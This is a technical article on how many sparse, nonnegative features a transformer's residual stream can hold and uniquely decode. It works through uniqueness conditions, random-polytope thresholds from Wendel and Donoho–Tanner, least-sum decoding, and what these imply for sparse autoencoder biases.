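# Nonnegative recovery thresholds and the capacity of superposition in residual streams

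## What does it mean to decode the features in a residual stream uniquely?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of d numbers for each token. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. A typical value of d, the stream's width, is 4,096.

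Attempts to read this vector usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has its own direction in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the text, such as mentioning cats or containing a question. The activation, the vector's value at one token and one layer, is then a sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

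In symbols, the model is

x = Az

where x is the activation, A is the dictionary (a matrix with d rows and N columns, one column per feature direction) and z is the code, the list of N feature strengths. Superposition means that N is larger than d. The equation then has more unknowns than equations, so if one z solves it and strengths may take either sign, infinitely many others solve it too.

Sparsity makes the problem tractable. Only a few features apply to any one token, so most entries of z are zero. A code is k-sparse if at most k entries are nonzero, and the set of active features is its support. The ratio δ = d/N is the number of dimensions per feature, and ρ = k/d is the number of active features per dimension. A stream of 4,096 dimensions that stores a million features, with 100 active at a time, has δ ≈ 0.004 and ρ ≈ 0.024. These definitions apply to a single location in the network.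 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats what the state can carry across several layers as a separate, open question.

### Sparse autoencoders and nonnegative strengths

Nobody knows A or z for a real model in advance. Researchers commonly estimate both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that they train on the model's activations. In the plain version described in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), an encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero.

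Strengths cannot be negative after a ReLU, and two other popular encoders also give nonnegative strengths in practice. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries, which are almost always positive when the dictionary has many thousands of features.

Another reason to treat feature strengths as nonnegative, unrelated to architecture, is that a text can discuss cats a lot, a little or not at all, but it can't discuss them a negative amount. Elhage and colleagues accordingly gave their artificial features strengths between 0 and 1, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make nonnegativity part of the linear representation hypothesis itself. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead proposes signed codes for features that tend to exclude one another.

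*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of finding A from that of finding z once A is known. Finding A is possibly the harder problem. In the paper's synthetic experiments, an iterative solver with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly, even for combinations of features absent from the training data. The same solver did not repair an SAE's errors when it used the dictionary the SAE had learned. Limits on k that assume A is known therefore describe the best case.

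### Stored features and active features

"How many features fit in d dimensions?" can mean how many features the dictionary can contain (N) or how many can be active at once before the activation stops determining them (k). Peng and colleagues call N the dictionary size and k the description length.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a minimal example with two features in a single dimension, one pointing to +1 and the other to −1. A reader can identify either feature when it is active alone, but if both are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when neither is active. So the dimension stores N = 2 features, but they can be decoded uniquely only when at most k = 1 is active. Claims that a layer can hold exponentially many features are about N, and they keep k small. The question here is how large k can be for a given d and N.

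### Four senses of "uniquely decodable"

The answer depends on what counts as decoding. Take three directions in the plane, all of length one:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Since a₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, one unit of feature 3 has the same effect on x as 0.6 units of feature 1 plus 0.8 units of feature 2. Every ambiguity in the example comes from substituting one for the other.

The most demanding sense, only-solution uniqueness, requires that no other nonnegative code, sparse or not, gives the same activation. Suppose feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, so x = (1, 0). The second coordinate of x is z₂ + 0.8z₃ = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero and the code must be (1, 0, 0). This argument requires nonnegativity but not sparsity. If negative values were allowed, (0.4, −0.8, 1) would give the same x. Feature 3 alone at strength 1 does not have a unique code in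 this sense, because (0.6, 0.8, 0) is nonnegative and gives the same activation.

A weaker requirement is that the true code be the sparsest, meaning that every other code for x has more active features. Feature 3 alone passes, with one active feature against two or three. Peng and colleagues show when this works in general. If two different k-sparse codes produce the same x, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A maps it to zero. So k-sparse codes are unique whenever A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero. In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so this condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Codes with two active features can tie, since a₁ + a₂ and 0.25a₁ + 1.25a₃ both equal (1, 1). Computation is a bigger problem, because finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general. Candès and Tao, in *Decoding by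 Linear Programming*, remark that it seems to require an exhaustive search over subsets of columns.

The usual substitute is least-sum decoding, which takes the nonnegative code with the smallest total strength. (For signed codes it minimises the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm.) This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For feature 3 alone, the true code has sum 1 and the two-feature alternative has sum 1.4, so the method succeeds. For x = (1, 1), the least-sum code is unique but wrong, because the true code (1, 1, 0) has sum 2, while (0.25, 0, 1.25) has sum 1.5. Recovery in this sense therefore requires the least-sum code to be unique and to equal the code that produced x. Recovery also depends on the lengths of the directions. Halving a₃ switches the least-sum code for x = (0.6, 0.8) from one active feature to two.

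Finally, a feature may be readable in one step, by taking the inner product of x with some probe vector. A probe that reads feature 3 exactly would have to be orthogonal to both a₁ and a₂, but the only such vector in the plane is zero. One-step readouts therefore either have some error or need a bias and a ReLU to cut it off. The table compares the four senses, using each feature's own direction as its probe.

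| True code | Only nonnegative code? | Sparsest? | Least sum? | Inner products with a₁, a₂, a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | yes | 1, 0, 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | no | yes | yes | 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | no | tied | yes | 1.6, 0.8, 1.6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | tied | no | 1, 1, 1.4 |

Subtracting 0.8 and applying a ReLU leaves only the correct feature above zero in the first two rows. In the last row, the same readout ranks feature 3 highest, though feature 3 is absent.

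If a code is the only nonnegative solution, it is also the sparsest nonnegative solution and the one with the smallest sum. One-step readability does not fit into this ordering. Consider three directions at 120 degrees to each other, an arrangement that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned. Each direction has inner product −½ with the other two, so when one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero, and the readout is exact. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same positive amount to every entry of z leaves x unchanged, and every activation has more than one nonnegative code.

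The distinction matters for SAEs because their encoder is a one-step readout. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE as an approximation to sparse coding whose output can differ from the code that exact inference would select. An SAE can therefore output the wrong features even when the activation uniquely determines the correct ones.

### Most supports or every support

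With nonnegative codes, whether least-sum decoding succeeds depends on which features are active, not on how strongly, so we can check the supports one by one. In the first example, all three single features pass. Among the pairs, {1, 3} and {2, 3} pass and {1, 2} fails. This dictionary can therefore handle one active feature if every support has to pass, or two if it is enough that most do.

The difference between these answers is important in high dimensions. The typical threshold is the largest ρ at which almost all supports of that size are recovered, and the uniform threshold is the largest ρ at which a single dictionary recovers every support of that size. Donoho and Tanner, who worked out much of the theory, call these the weak and strong thresholds. They treat supports as faces of a polytope and study which faces survive a random projection into d dimensions. *Counting faces of randomly-projected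 polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* shows that a typical face survives somewhat below the weak threshold but not somewhat above it. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) shows that the projected polytope has nearly as many faces as the original below the weak threshold and exactly as many below the strong one. Nonnegative codes and signed codes each have their own pair of threshold curves.

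The relevant threshold depends on the use. A guarantee that no combination of features can be misread requires the uniform threshold. The typical threshold is a better guide to average reconstruction quality, but "almost all supports" gives every combination equal weight. In real text, features that go together in the world are active together far more often than chance would predict, so the rare supports where recovery fails could be among the common ones in practice.

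### The compressed-sensing bound and its missing constant

Compressed sensing studies when a sparse vector can be recovered from a small number of linear measurements. Elhage and colleagues used it to argue for a limit on superposition. They noted that, in various settings, a k-sparse vector with N entries can be recovered from d measurements only if d is at least of the order of k log(N/k). An appendix applies this to their toy network. If the network reproduces every sparse input with sufficient accuracy, and its compression matrix roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, then the network can be turned into a compressed-sensing algorithm by keeping the k largest entries of its output and solving for the exact strengths at those positions. A known lower bound for such algorithms then applies to the network. That bound is for sparse vectors whose entries can have either sign, although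 the toy features are never negative.

If k is fixed, the formula lets N grow exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is misleading for their setting, where each feature is active with a fixed probability p. In that setting k is about pN, so N can grow only in proportion to d. With p = 0.001 and a constant of one, the formula allows about 145 features per dimension.

Later work made this connection central. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, propose three steps: networks trained to classify recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing, compressed sensing gives the conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing, and interpretability measures check the result. The preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), plots the boundary d = k log(N/k) for the widths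 of several real models and states that the formula omits any constant factor. It also acknowledges a gap between the first two steps, because the theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, use the same bound for least-sum decoding of signed codes and show that one-step linear readouts need d to grow almost as k².

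The constant omitted from the bound strongly affects the estimate of k, the number of features that can be active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the bound with a million features, 100 of them active, and arrive at about 920 dimensions, which fits within a width of 4,096. Their estimate is 100 × ln(10,000), which assumes a constant of one. A constant of two gives about 1,840 dimensions, and a constant of five gives about 4,600, which exceeds that width. With constants of one, two and five, a stream of 4,096 dimensions could have roughly 545, 247 or 88 features active at once. The formula also has the same form whether the guarantee covers every support or almost every one.

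A sign constraint can change k without changing d or N, as in the triangle of directions at 120 degrees. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The nonnegative codes for that activation are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0, and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which is the true code. By symmetry, least-sum decoding recovers every pair. If strengths can be negative, t = −1 gives the code (0, 0, −1), whose absolute sum is 1 instead of 2, so the decoder returns a negative amount of feature 3 and misses both active features. Least-sum decoding therefore works for up to two active features when codes are nonnegative but only one when they are signed, with d = 2 and N = 3 in both cases.

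## When does an activation have only one nonnegative code?

If an activation x has only one nonnegative code, any method that returns a nonnegative code reproducing x exactly must return the true one. Donoho and Tanner point out in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* that this includes methods that minimise the sum of squares or a negative entropy. But uniqueness depends on the whole dictionary, including the inactive features.

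### All directions on one side of a hyperplane

Suppose the dictionary contains a direction a and its opposite, −a. Raising both strengths by the same amount, say 5, adds 5a − 5a = 0 to the activation. Every activation therefore has infinitely many nonnegative codes. Making the true code sparser does not make it unique, because the other codes don't have to be sparse.

Any set of directions that sums to zero with positive weights causes the same problem as the three directions at 120 degrees. The half-space condition excludes all such sets. It requires some vector h that has a positive inner product with every feature direction, so all N directions lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, write M⁺ for the class of dictionaries with this property and prove that uniqueness requires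 it.

Their proof has two steps. The first shows that either h exists or the origin lies in the convex hull of the directions, which is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If the origin lies outside the hull, some hyperplane strictly separates the two, and its normal vector, pointed towards the hull, can serve as h. If the origin lies in the hull, there are weights w with Aw = 0. Then no h can exist, because the inner product of h with Aw would have to be both positive, as a sum of positive terms, and zero.

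In the second step, suppose the half-space condition fails and take those weights w. If z is any nonnegative code and t is any positive number, then z + tw is also nonnegative, and A(z + tw) = Az. So every activation that has a nonnegative code has infinitely many, including x = 0.

When the condition holds, x = 0 has only the zero code. The inner product of h with x is the sum of the nonnegative strengths, each weighted by the positive number h·aᵢ, so if x is zero, every strength must be zero. For any other activation, this sum is fixed and positive, but several codes may still produce the same activation. For example, the earlier dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition with h = (1, 1), yet the activation produced by feature 3 alone has a second code.

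### A test for each support

We can use a similar argument to decide whether a particular support is uniquely decodable. Suppose some h has inner product zero with each of the k active directions and a positive inner product with each inactive one. Then h·x = 0, so no nonnegative code for x can use an inactive feature, because that would make h·x positive. If the active directions are also linearly independent, only one set of strengths produces x, so the code is unique.

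In the example, h = (0, 1) works for feature 1, because its inner products with the three directions are 0, 1 and 0.8. For feature 3, h would have to be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). The inner products of that vector with the directions of features 1 and 2 have opposite signs, so no suitable h exists.

Since h must be orthogonal to the k active directions, it lies in a space of d − k dimensions. Only the part of each inactive direction that lies in this space affects its inner product with h. A support therefore passes when the projections of the N − k inactive directions onto this space satisfy the half-space condition. If they do not, some nonnegative combination of inactive directions equals a combination of the active ones. Adding a small multiple of the inactive combination and adjusting the active strengths to compensate then gives a second code for the same activation.

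Whether a code is unique therefore depends on whether N − k projected vectors in d − k dimensions lie on one side of a hyperplane. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (Leroux, 2023) uses the same projection to study the faces of random polytopes.

### Random directions and coin tosses

For random directions, a formula known as Wendel's theorem gives the exact probability that the half-space condition holds. If N directions in d dimensions are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin, and any d of them are linearly independent, the probability is

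P(d, N) = 2^−(N−1) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Each coin toss picks the sign of one direction, that is, which way it points along a fixed line through the origin. With N lines, there are 2^N equally likely outcomes. Each line has a perpendicular hyperplane through the origin, and an outcome satisfies the half-space condition if some h lies on the chosen side of all N hyperplanes. The hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one successful outcome. The number of regions is twice the sum in square brackets, by a formula of Schläfli that *Random Cones in High Dimensions I* (Godland, Kabluchko and Thäle, 2020) uses in its account of the theorem. Dividing by 2^N gives P(d, N). In the plane, the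 perpendiculars to three lines make six regions, so six of the eight outcomes succeed and the probability is ¾. In the other two, the directions are spread around the origin like the triangle at 120 degrees.

The formula doesn't depend on the positions of the lines, so the directions need not be nearly orthogonal or evenly spread. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the theorem for vectors that may depend on one another, as long as flipping the signs of any of them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. They prove this by continuously deforming one configuration of vectors into another and tracking the convex hulls for all the sign choices. Whenever one hull starts to contain the origin, another stops containing it, so the number of hulls containing the origin stays the same.

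Strict linear independence also matters little in high dimensions. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that Wendel's probability holds for vectors with independent symmetric entries, including discrete ones, up to an error that shrinks exponentially with d. A dictionary could therefore contain clusters of related features and still follow the formula. The important assumption is that each feature is equally likely to point either way along its line.

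Combining the theorem with the projection argument gives the probability that a code with k active features is the only nonnegative code. It is P(d − k, N − k), the probability of at most d − k − 1 heads in N − k − 1 tosses. Donoho and Tanner write the same number as

1 − P(N − d, N − k)

because they apply Wendel's theorem to the null space of A (the set of vectors that A maps to zero), which has N − d dimensions. Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, use the shorter form. The two agree because exchanging heads and tails turns one into the other.

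For d = 10, k = 2 and N = 15 features, the probability that the code is unique equals the probability of getting at most 7 heads in 12 tosses, which is 3,302/4,096, or about 0.81. With N = 30, it equals the probability of getting at most 7 heads in 27 tosses, which is about 0.01. The table gives the probabilities for other cases with d = 10. The k = 0 column gives the probability that the half-space condition holds.

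| Features N | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

### The threshold at two features per dimension

The coin-toss form also gives the typical threshold. In a large number of tosses, the fraction of heads is almost certainly close to one half. The event "at most d − k − 1 heads in N − k − 1 tosses" is therefore almost certain if d − k is clearly larger than (N − k)/2, and almost impossible if it is clearly smaller. The two are equal when k = 2d − N, where the probability is exactly one half, as the table shows for N = 15 with k = 5 and for N = 20 with k = 0. Dividing by d and recalling that N/d = 1/δ gives

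ρ = max(0, 2 − 1/δ).

Below this line, almost every support has unique codes in the limit of large d, and above it almost none does. With N = 1.25d, for example, up to 0.75d features can be active. This maximum falls to 0.5d at N = 1.5d and to zero at N = 2d.

Beyond N = 2d, the half-space condition itself fails. The number of active features then doesn't matter, because even the zero activation has more than one code. The change is abrupt. Hug and Schneider show that if N exceeds 2d by c√d, the probability that the condition holds tends to Φ(−c/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, and increasing N from 8,064 to 8,320 lowers the probability from about 92% to about 8%. For a million features, the standard binomial tail bound that Hug and Schneider use gives a probability below 10^−200,000.

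These results assume directions with symmetric signs, which is the least favourable case for independent directions. Wagner and Welzl proved that, among distributions with a density, independent samples are most likely to surround the origin when every hyperplane through the origin splits the probability in half. Leroux proves the same upper bound for every distribution that gives zero probability to hyperplanes. If we project out the active directions and then apply the bound, it follows that the probability of uniqueness is at least P(d − k, N − k). A dictionary of independent directions with a systematic tilt can exceed this minimum, possibly by a lot.

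The uniform threshold is much lower than the typical one. Donoho and Tanner bound the probability that any support fails by adding up the failure probabilities of all of them. The total tends to zero when ρ is below the point where

H(δ) + δH(ρ) − (1 − ρδ) ln 2 = 0

with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At N = 1.5d the solution is ρ ≈ 0.014. In 4,096 dimensions the typical threshold would then allow about 2,048 active features, but the guarantee for every support covers only about 58. Hug and Schneider show that the expected number of failing supports grows without limit just above this curve. That makes it the exact switching point for the expected number, although a large expected number does not by itself prove that a given dictionary will have a failure.

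So for random directions with arbitrary signs, requiring the nonnegative code to be unique allows fewer than two features per dimension. This is far less superposition than a million features in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 244 per dimension.

### A row of ones

Adding a row of ones to the dictionary removes this limit. Let the other d − 1 rows contain independent standard normal numbers. The vector h that picks out the row of ones has inner product 1 with every direction, so the half-space condition always holds. Donoho and Tanner prove that the typical and uniform thresholds then become those they had previously found for random projections of the simplex, which are positive at every δ > 0. On a square plot with δ and ρ each running from 0 to 1, the region below the typical threshold grows from about 31% of the area to about 56%. Most of the important change is at δ below one half,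 where the region was previously empty.

The simplex thresholds also apply to least-sum decoding of nonnegative codes. Because the dictionary has a row of ones, one coordinate of x is the sum of all the strengths. Every nonnegative code for x has this same sum, so least-sum decoding cannot distinguish between them and recovers the true code only if there are no others. The two senses of uniqueness are therefore equivalent for this dictionary.

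A dictionary needs more than the half-space condition, since random directions that happen to satisfy it still make a poor dictionary. Hug and Schneider, along with Godland and colleagues, study random directions given that they all lie in a half-space. For fixed k and δ below one half, the expected fraction of supports with unique codes tends to (2δ)^k. With δ ≈ 0.004, about 8 in every 1,000 features would be uniquely decodable when active alone, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs would be.

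Rescaling the directions explains the difference. Dividing each direction aᵢ by h·aᵢ and multiplying its strength by the same number leaves the activation and the set of active features unchanged. Every rescaled direction has inner product 1 with h, so the N directions become points in a hyperplane of dimension d − 1. A support has unique codes exactly when its points form a face of the convex hull of all N points. Normal random entries next to a row of ones produce a round cloud of points, and in high dimensions small groups of points in such a cloud tend to lie on the outside of the hull. If the directions barely fit into a half-space, some of the values h·aᵢ are close to zero. Dividing by these values moves the corresponding points far away, and the hull of those distant points then contains most of the others.

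The tilt has to be even across features, but it can be very slight. In the dictionary with a row of ones, each direction has a length of about √d and a component of 1 along h. For d = 4,096, the cosine between each direction and h is about 1/64, so each direction is within one degree of being perpendicular to h. The tilt would be hard to detect by comparing pairs of directions, because it adds only about 1/4,096 to the cosine between two typical directions.

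Other dictionaries with positive entries behave similarly. Wang and colleagues consider random matrices of zeros and ones in equal proportion, with an added row of ones, and prove that for any fixed δ, every support up to some constant fraction of N has unique codes with overwhelming probability. Their proof adds up the rows of the dictionary. Every column has nearly the same sum, so in any vector that the dictionary maps to zero, the positive entries must have nearly the same total size as the negative ones. By a separate property of random matrices, no small set of entries can make up close to half of the vector's total absolute size. The vector must therefore have many positive and many negative entries, which is equivalent to uniqueness, as explained below. They also prove a linear limit for sparse 0–1 matrices built from expander graphs, in which each feature affects only some of the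 coordinates.

A positive mean plays the same role for more general random entries. *Sparse Non-Negative Recovery from Biased Subgaussian Measurements using NNLS* (2019) combines M⁺ with a condition on the null space to recover sparse codes by nonnegative least squares. This method minimises the reconstruction error over nonnegative codes and needs no sparsity penalty or advance estimate of the noise.

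### Mean activations and the biases of sparse autoencoders

Activations in a layer may have an average m that is far from zero. Whether this helps make the code unique depends on where the average comes from. Suppose first that the layer adds a constant vector c to every activation, so that x = c + Az. If c is known, subtracting it leaves Az, so the offset has no effect on whether the strengths z are unique.

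Alternatively, the mean may come from the features themselves, because each direction has a positive component along m. The half-space condition then holds with h = m. The activation's component along m is a weighted sum of the feature strengths, so it rises whenever any feature becomes stronger. If the mean comes only from a constant offset, that component stays fixed unless individual features happen to contribute to it. A large mean is therefore not enough to establish the condition. One very common feature could also produce a large mean while other features still came in opposite pairs.

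If the mean activation is zero, however, the condition certainly fails. Assume that x = Az exactly, with nonnegative codes, and let μ be the list of average strengths. Averaging both sides gives Aμ = 0. The entries of μ are nonnegative, and at least one is positive unless the features are never active. So adding μ to any code gives a different nonnegative code for the same activation.

Many SAEs subtract a constant vector b, the decoder bias, from the activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. If b equals the mean activation and the reconstruction errors average to zero, then the average strengths μ of the SAE's features satisfy Aμ = 0, where A is now the SAE's learned dictionary. The learned dictionary must then violate the half-space condition, so no activation has a unique nonnegative code in it, even if the model's own features satisfy the condition.

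The same thing happens when the dictionary's first row is all ones. The first coordinate of x is then the total strength, so subtracting the mean makes it negative for every activation with below-average total strength. No nonnegative combination of the original directions has a negative first coordinate. To fit the centred activations, an SAE would have to learn some directions whose first coordinate is negative.

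Many SAEs learn b during training, and then it need not equal the mean. If b is free to vary and training minimises the squared error (with any penalty applying to the strengths only), the best b makes the average error zero, which gives

Aμ = m − b.

The best bias is therefore the mean activation minus the average contribution of the features, so it can end up near the value the activation would have with no features active. When m − b is not zero, checking the half-space condition requires solving a linear program on the learned directions, because the equation does not determine whether the condition holds. Trained SAEs can also learn pairs of opposite directions, and a single exactly opposite pair violates the condition.

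### The largest number of active features that any arrangement allows

A carefully designed dictionary can do much better than a random one, up to a limit that depends only on d. Wang and colleagues state that every nonnegative code with at most k active features is unique exactly when each nonzero vector w with Aw = 0 has at least k + 1 positive entries and at least k + 1 negative ones. The limit is easy to derive from this condition.

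To see why, suppose w has k or fewer negative entries. Moving those entries to the other side of Aw = 0 makes them positive and gives two different nonnegative codes with the same activation, one of which has at most k active features. If w has k or fewer positive entries, the same argument applies to −w. Conversely, suppose a k-sparse code z and a different nonnegative code z′ give the same activation. Then z′ − z can be negative only where z is active, so it has at most k negative entries.

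Now take any d + 1 directions from the dictionary. In d dimensions they must be linearly dependent, so some nonzero w with Aw = 0 has at most d + 1 nonzero entries. It needs at least 2k + 2 of them. Hence d + 1 ≥ 2k + 2, or

d ≥ 2k + 1.

With 4,096 dimensions, no dictionary with more than 4,096 features can make every code with 2,048 active features unique, and the best possible guarantee is k = 2,047. A typical threshold can be higher. With N = 6,000 random directions, codes are unique for most supports up to a size of about 2d − N = 2,192, but some supports of that size, and some much smaller ones, are undecodable.

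The bound is attainable for any number of features. Set d = 2k + 1, give each feature its own angle t between 0 and 360 degrees, and use the column

(1, cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt).

Donoho and Tanner use evenly spaced angles, which makes A the low-frequency part of a Fourier matrix, and derive the result from a count of the negative entries in high-frequency sequences. There is also a direct proof through the test for supports. Suppose the active features have angles t₁, …, tₖ, and consider the product

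(1 − cos(t − t₁)) × … × (1 − cos(t − tₖ)).

Each factor is zero at one active angle and positive everywhere else, so the product is zero on the active features and positive on all the inactive ones. Expanding the product gives a linear combination of 1, cos t, sin t and so on up to cos kt and sin kt. Its coefficients form a vector h whose inner product with each column is the product's value at that feature's angle, so h satisfies the test. A nonzero combination of these functions has at most 2k zeros in one full turn, so any 2k + 1 columns are linearly independent, and so are the k active ones. Every support of size k therefore passes, and the argument does not depend on N.

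If we drop the coordinate of ones, the convex hull of these points is a cyclic polytope. Any k of its corners form a face, which makes it k-neighborly. Linial and Novik, in *How Neighborly Can a Centrally Symmetric Polytope Be?*, cite the result that a polytope in D dimensions with at least D + 2 corners can be at most ⌊D/2⌋-neighborly (D/2 rounded down), and that cyclic polytopes reach this limit. Here D is d − 1 = 2k, which gives the same value of k.

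Donoho and Tanner found in experiments that the result fails drastically without the row of ones. For evenly spaced angles, this is because each of the remaining rows sums to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature would leave the activation unchanged.

With d = 3 and k = 1, the columns are (1, cos t, sin t), so the last two coordinates of each column give a point on the unit circle. The first coordinate of x is the total strength. Dividing the other two by it gives an average of these points, weighted by strength. Finding a nonnegative code for x then means writing the resulting point as a weighted average of the corners of an N-sided polygon.

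If one feature is active, the given point is a corner. A corner is not an average of any other corners, so the code is unique, and this is true for a polygon with a million corners as well as for a square. If two neighbouring features are active, the point lies on an edge. Only the two ends of the edge can produce it, so this code is unique too. If two features that are not neighbours are active, the point lies inside the polygon, where other combinations of corners can reach it. In the square, with angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the columns are

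(1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1).

Features 1 and 3 together give (2, 0, 0), and so do features 2 and 4. The other four of the six pairs in the square are neighbours and decode uniquely. In a polygon with N corners, the fraction of pairs that decode uniquely is 2/(N − 1), or about 0.2% for N = 1,000. This arrangement can store any number of features in three dimensions if they are active one at a time, but nearly all pairs are ambiguous once N is large. The corners also crowd together as N grows, so decoding even a single feature requires telling almost identical directions apart, which a little noise can prevent.

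## How many active features can be recovered when the directions are random?

With 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, every activation that has a nonnegative code has infinitely many. A decoder therefore has to choose one, either the sparsest or the one whose entries have the smallest sum. We assume for now that the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each column of A is then equally likely to point in any direction, and in high dimensions the columns have nearly equal lengths.

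### Choosing the sparsest code

Random directions are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. A therefore maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero as long as 2k is at most d. By the condition given earlier, every code with up to d/2 active features is then sparser than any other code that A maps to the same vector. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 2,048 active features, however many features the dictionary contains.

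Some codes with just over d/2 active features fail. Any 4,097 directions have weights w with Aw = 0, and in general position none of these weights is zero. As before, the positive and negative weights give two nonnegative codes for the same activation. Because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, the signs of the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In about 2.5% of all sets of 4,097 directions, the signs split as evenly as possible, which gives one code with 2,049 active features and another with 2,048. If the first is the true code, the rule returns the wrong one.

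Such failures occur only at very particular strengths, which we can show by counting dimensions. For a fixed support of k features, where k is less than d, the activations fill a k-dimensional region as the strengths vary. A competing support with at most k features can only produce activations in the span of its own directions, which overlaps the span of the first support in fewer than k dimensions. If the two supports together contain at most d features, the overlap is spanned by the fewer than k features they share. If they contain more than d, the overlap has at most 2k − d dimensions, which is also less than k.

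An overlap of lower dimension has no volume within the k-dimensional region, just as a line has no area in a plane. There are finitely many competing supports, so the overlaps together have no volume either. If the strengths come from a continuous distribution, the activation lies outside every overlap with probability one, and the true code is the sparsest. The argument holds for up to d − 1 active features, or 4,095 in the example, and fails at d because any d directions in general position span the whole space.

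So the sparsest code would be right for up to 2,048 active features in every case and for up to 4,095 in almost every case. But finding it generally requires an exhaustive search, and with 65,536 features there are about 4 × 10^41 subsets of size ten.

The difficulty of recovery depends on the dictionary. Stojnic (2013), in *A rigorous geometry-probability equivalence in characterization of ℓ1-optimization*, notes that if one can design both the dictionary and the decoder, methods from Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes recover every code with up to d/2 active features in roughly N³ steps. The NP-hardness mentioned earlier applies when the dictionary is given, as it is in a trained network, unless training happens to produce the structure these decoders use.

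### Least-sum decoding and the faces of a simplex

Least-sum decoding replaces the search with a linear program. It succeeds if the active directions are linearly independent and some vector h has inner product 1 with every active direction and less than 1 with every inactive one. For any nonnegative code that produces x, h·x is the sum of the code's strengths, each weighted by h·aᵢ. These weights are at most 1, so the code's total strength is at least h·x. The true code uses only features with weight 1, so its total equals h·x, which is the minimum. Any other code with the same total would also have to use only active features, but linear independence means that only the true code can do this and still produce x.

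The test resembles the one for only-solution uniqueness, which required inner products of zero and above zero. In the earlier dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector h = (1, 0.5) works for the pair {1, 3} because its inner products with the three columns are 1, 0.5 and 1. The pair {1, 2} fails because h would have to be (1, 1), whose inner product with the third column is 1.4.

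The test has a geometric meaning. The nonnegative codes with total strength at most 1 form a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron. Its corners are the zero code and the N codes with a single feature at strength 1. Any k of the single-feature corners span a face of the simplex, and this face contains the codes that use only those k features and have total strength 1. Multiplying by A maps the simplex onto a polytope P in d dimensions, the convex hull of the origin and the N feature directions.

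Flattening pushes some of the simplex's faces into the interior of P. Others survive, meaning that their images are still faces of P. A face of a polytope is the part that lies on some hyperplane when the rest of the polytope lies strictly on one side. The points whose inner product with h is 1 form such a hyperplane, which contains the active directions and has the inactive directions and the origin on one side. So if a suitable h exists, the face corresponding to the active directions has survived.

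The converse also holds. Suppose the face has not survived, and let x be the activation in which all k active features have strength 1/k. The smallest face of P that contains x then has a corner other than the active directions. Since x lies in the interior of that face, it is a weighted average of all the face's corners, with positive weights. These weights give a second nonnegative code for x, whose total is at most 1 because weight on the origin doesn't count. The true code has total 1, so it is at best tied for the smallest total. Least-sum decoding therefore succeeds for a support exactly when the corresponding face survives, regardless of the strengths.

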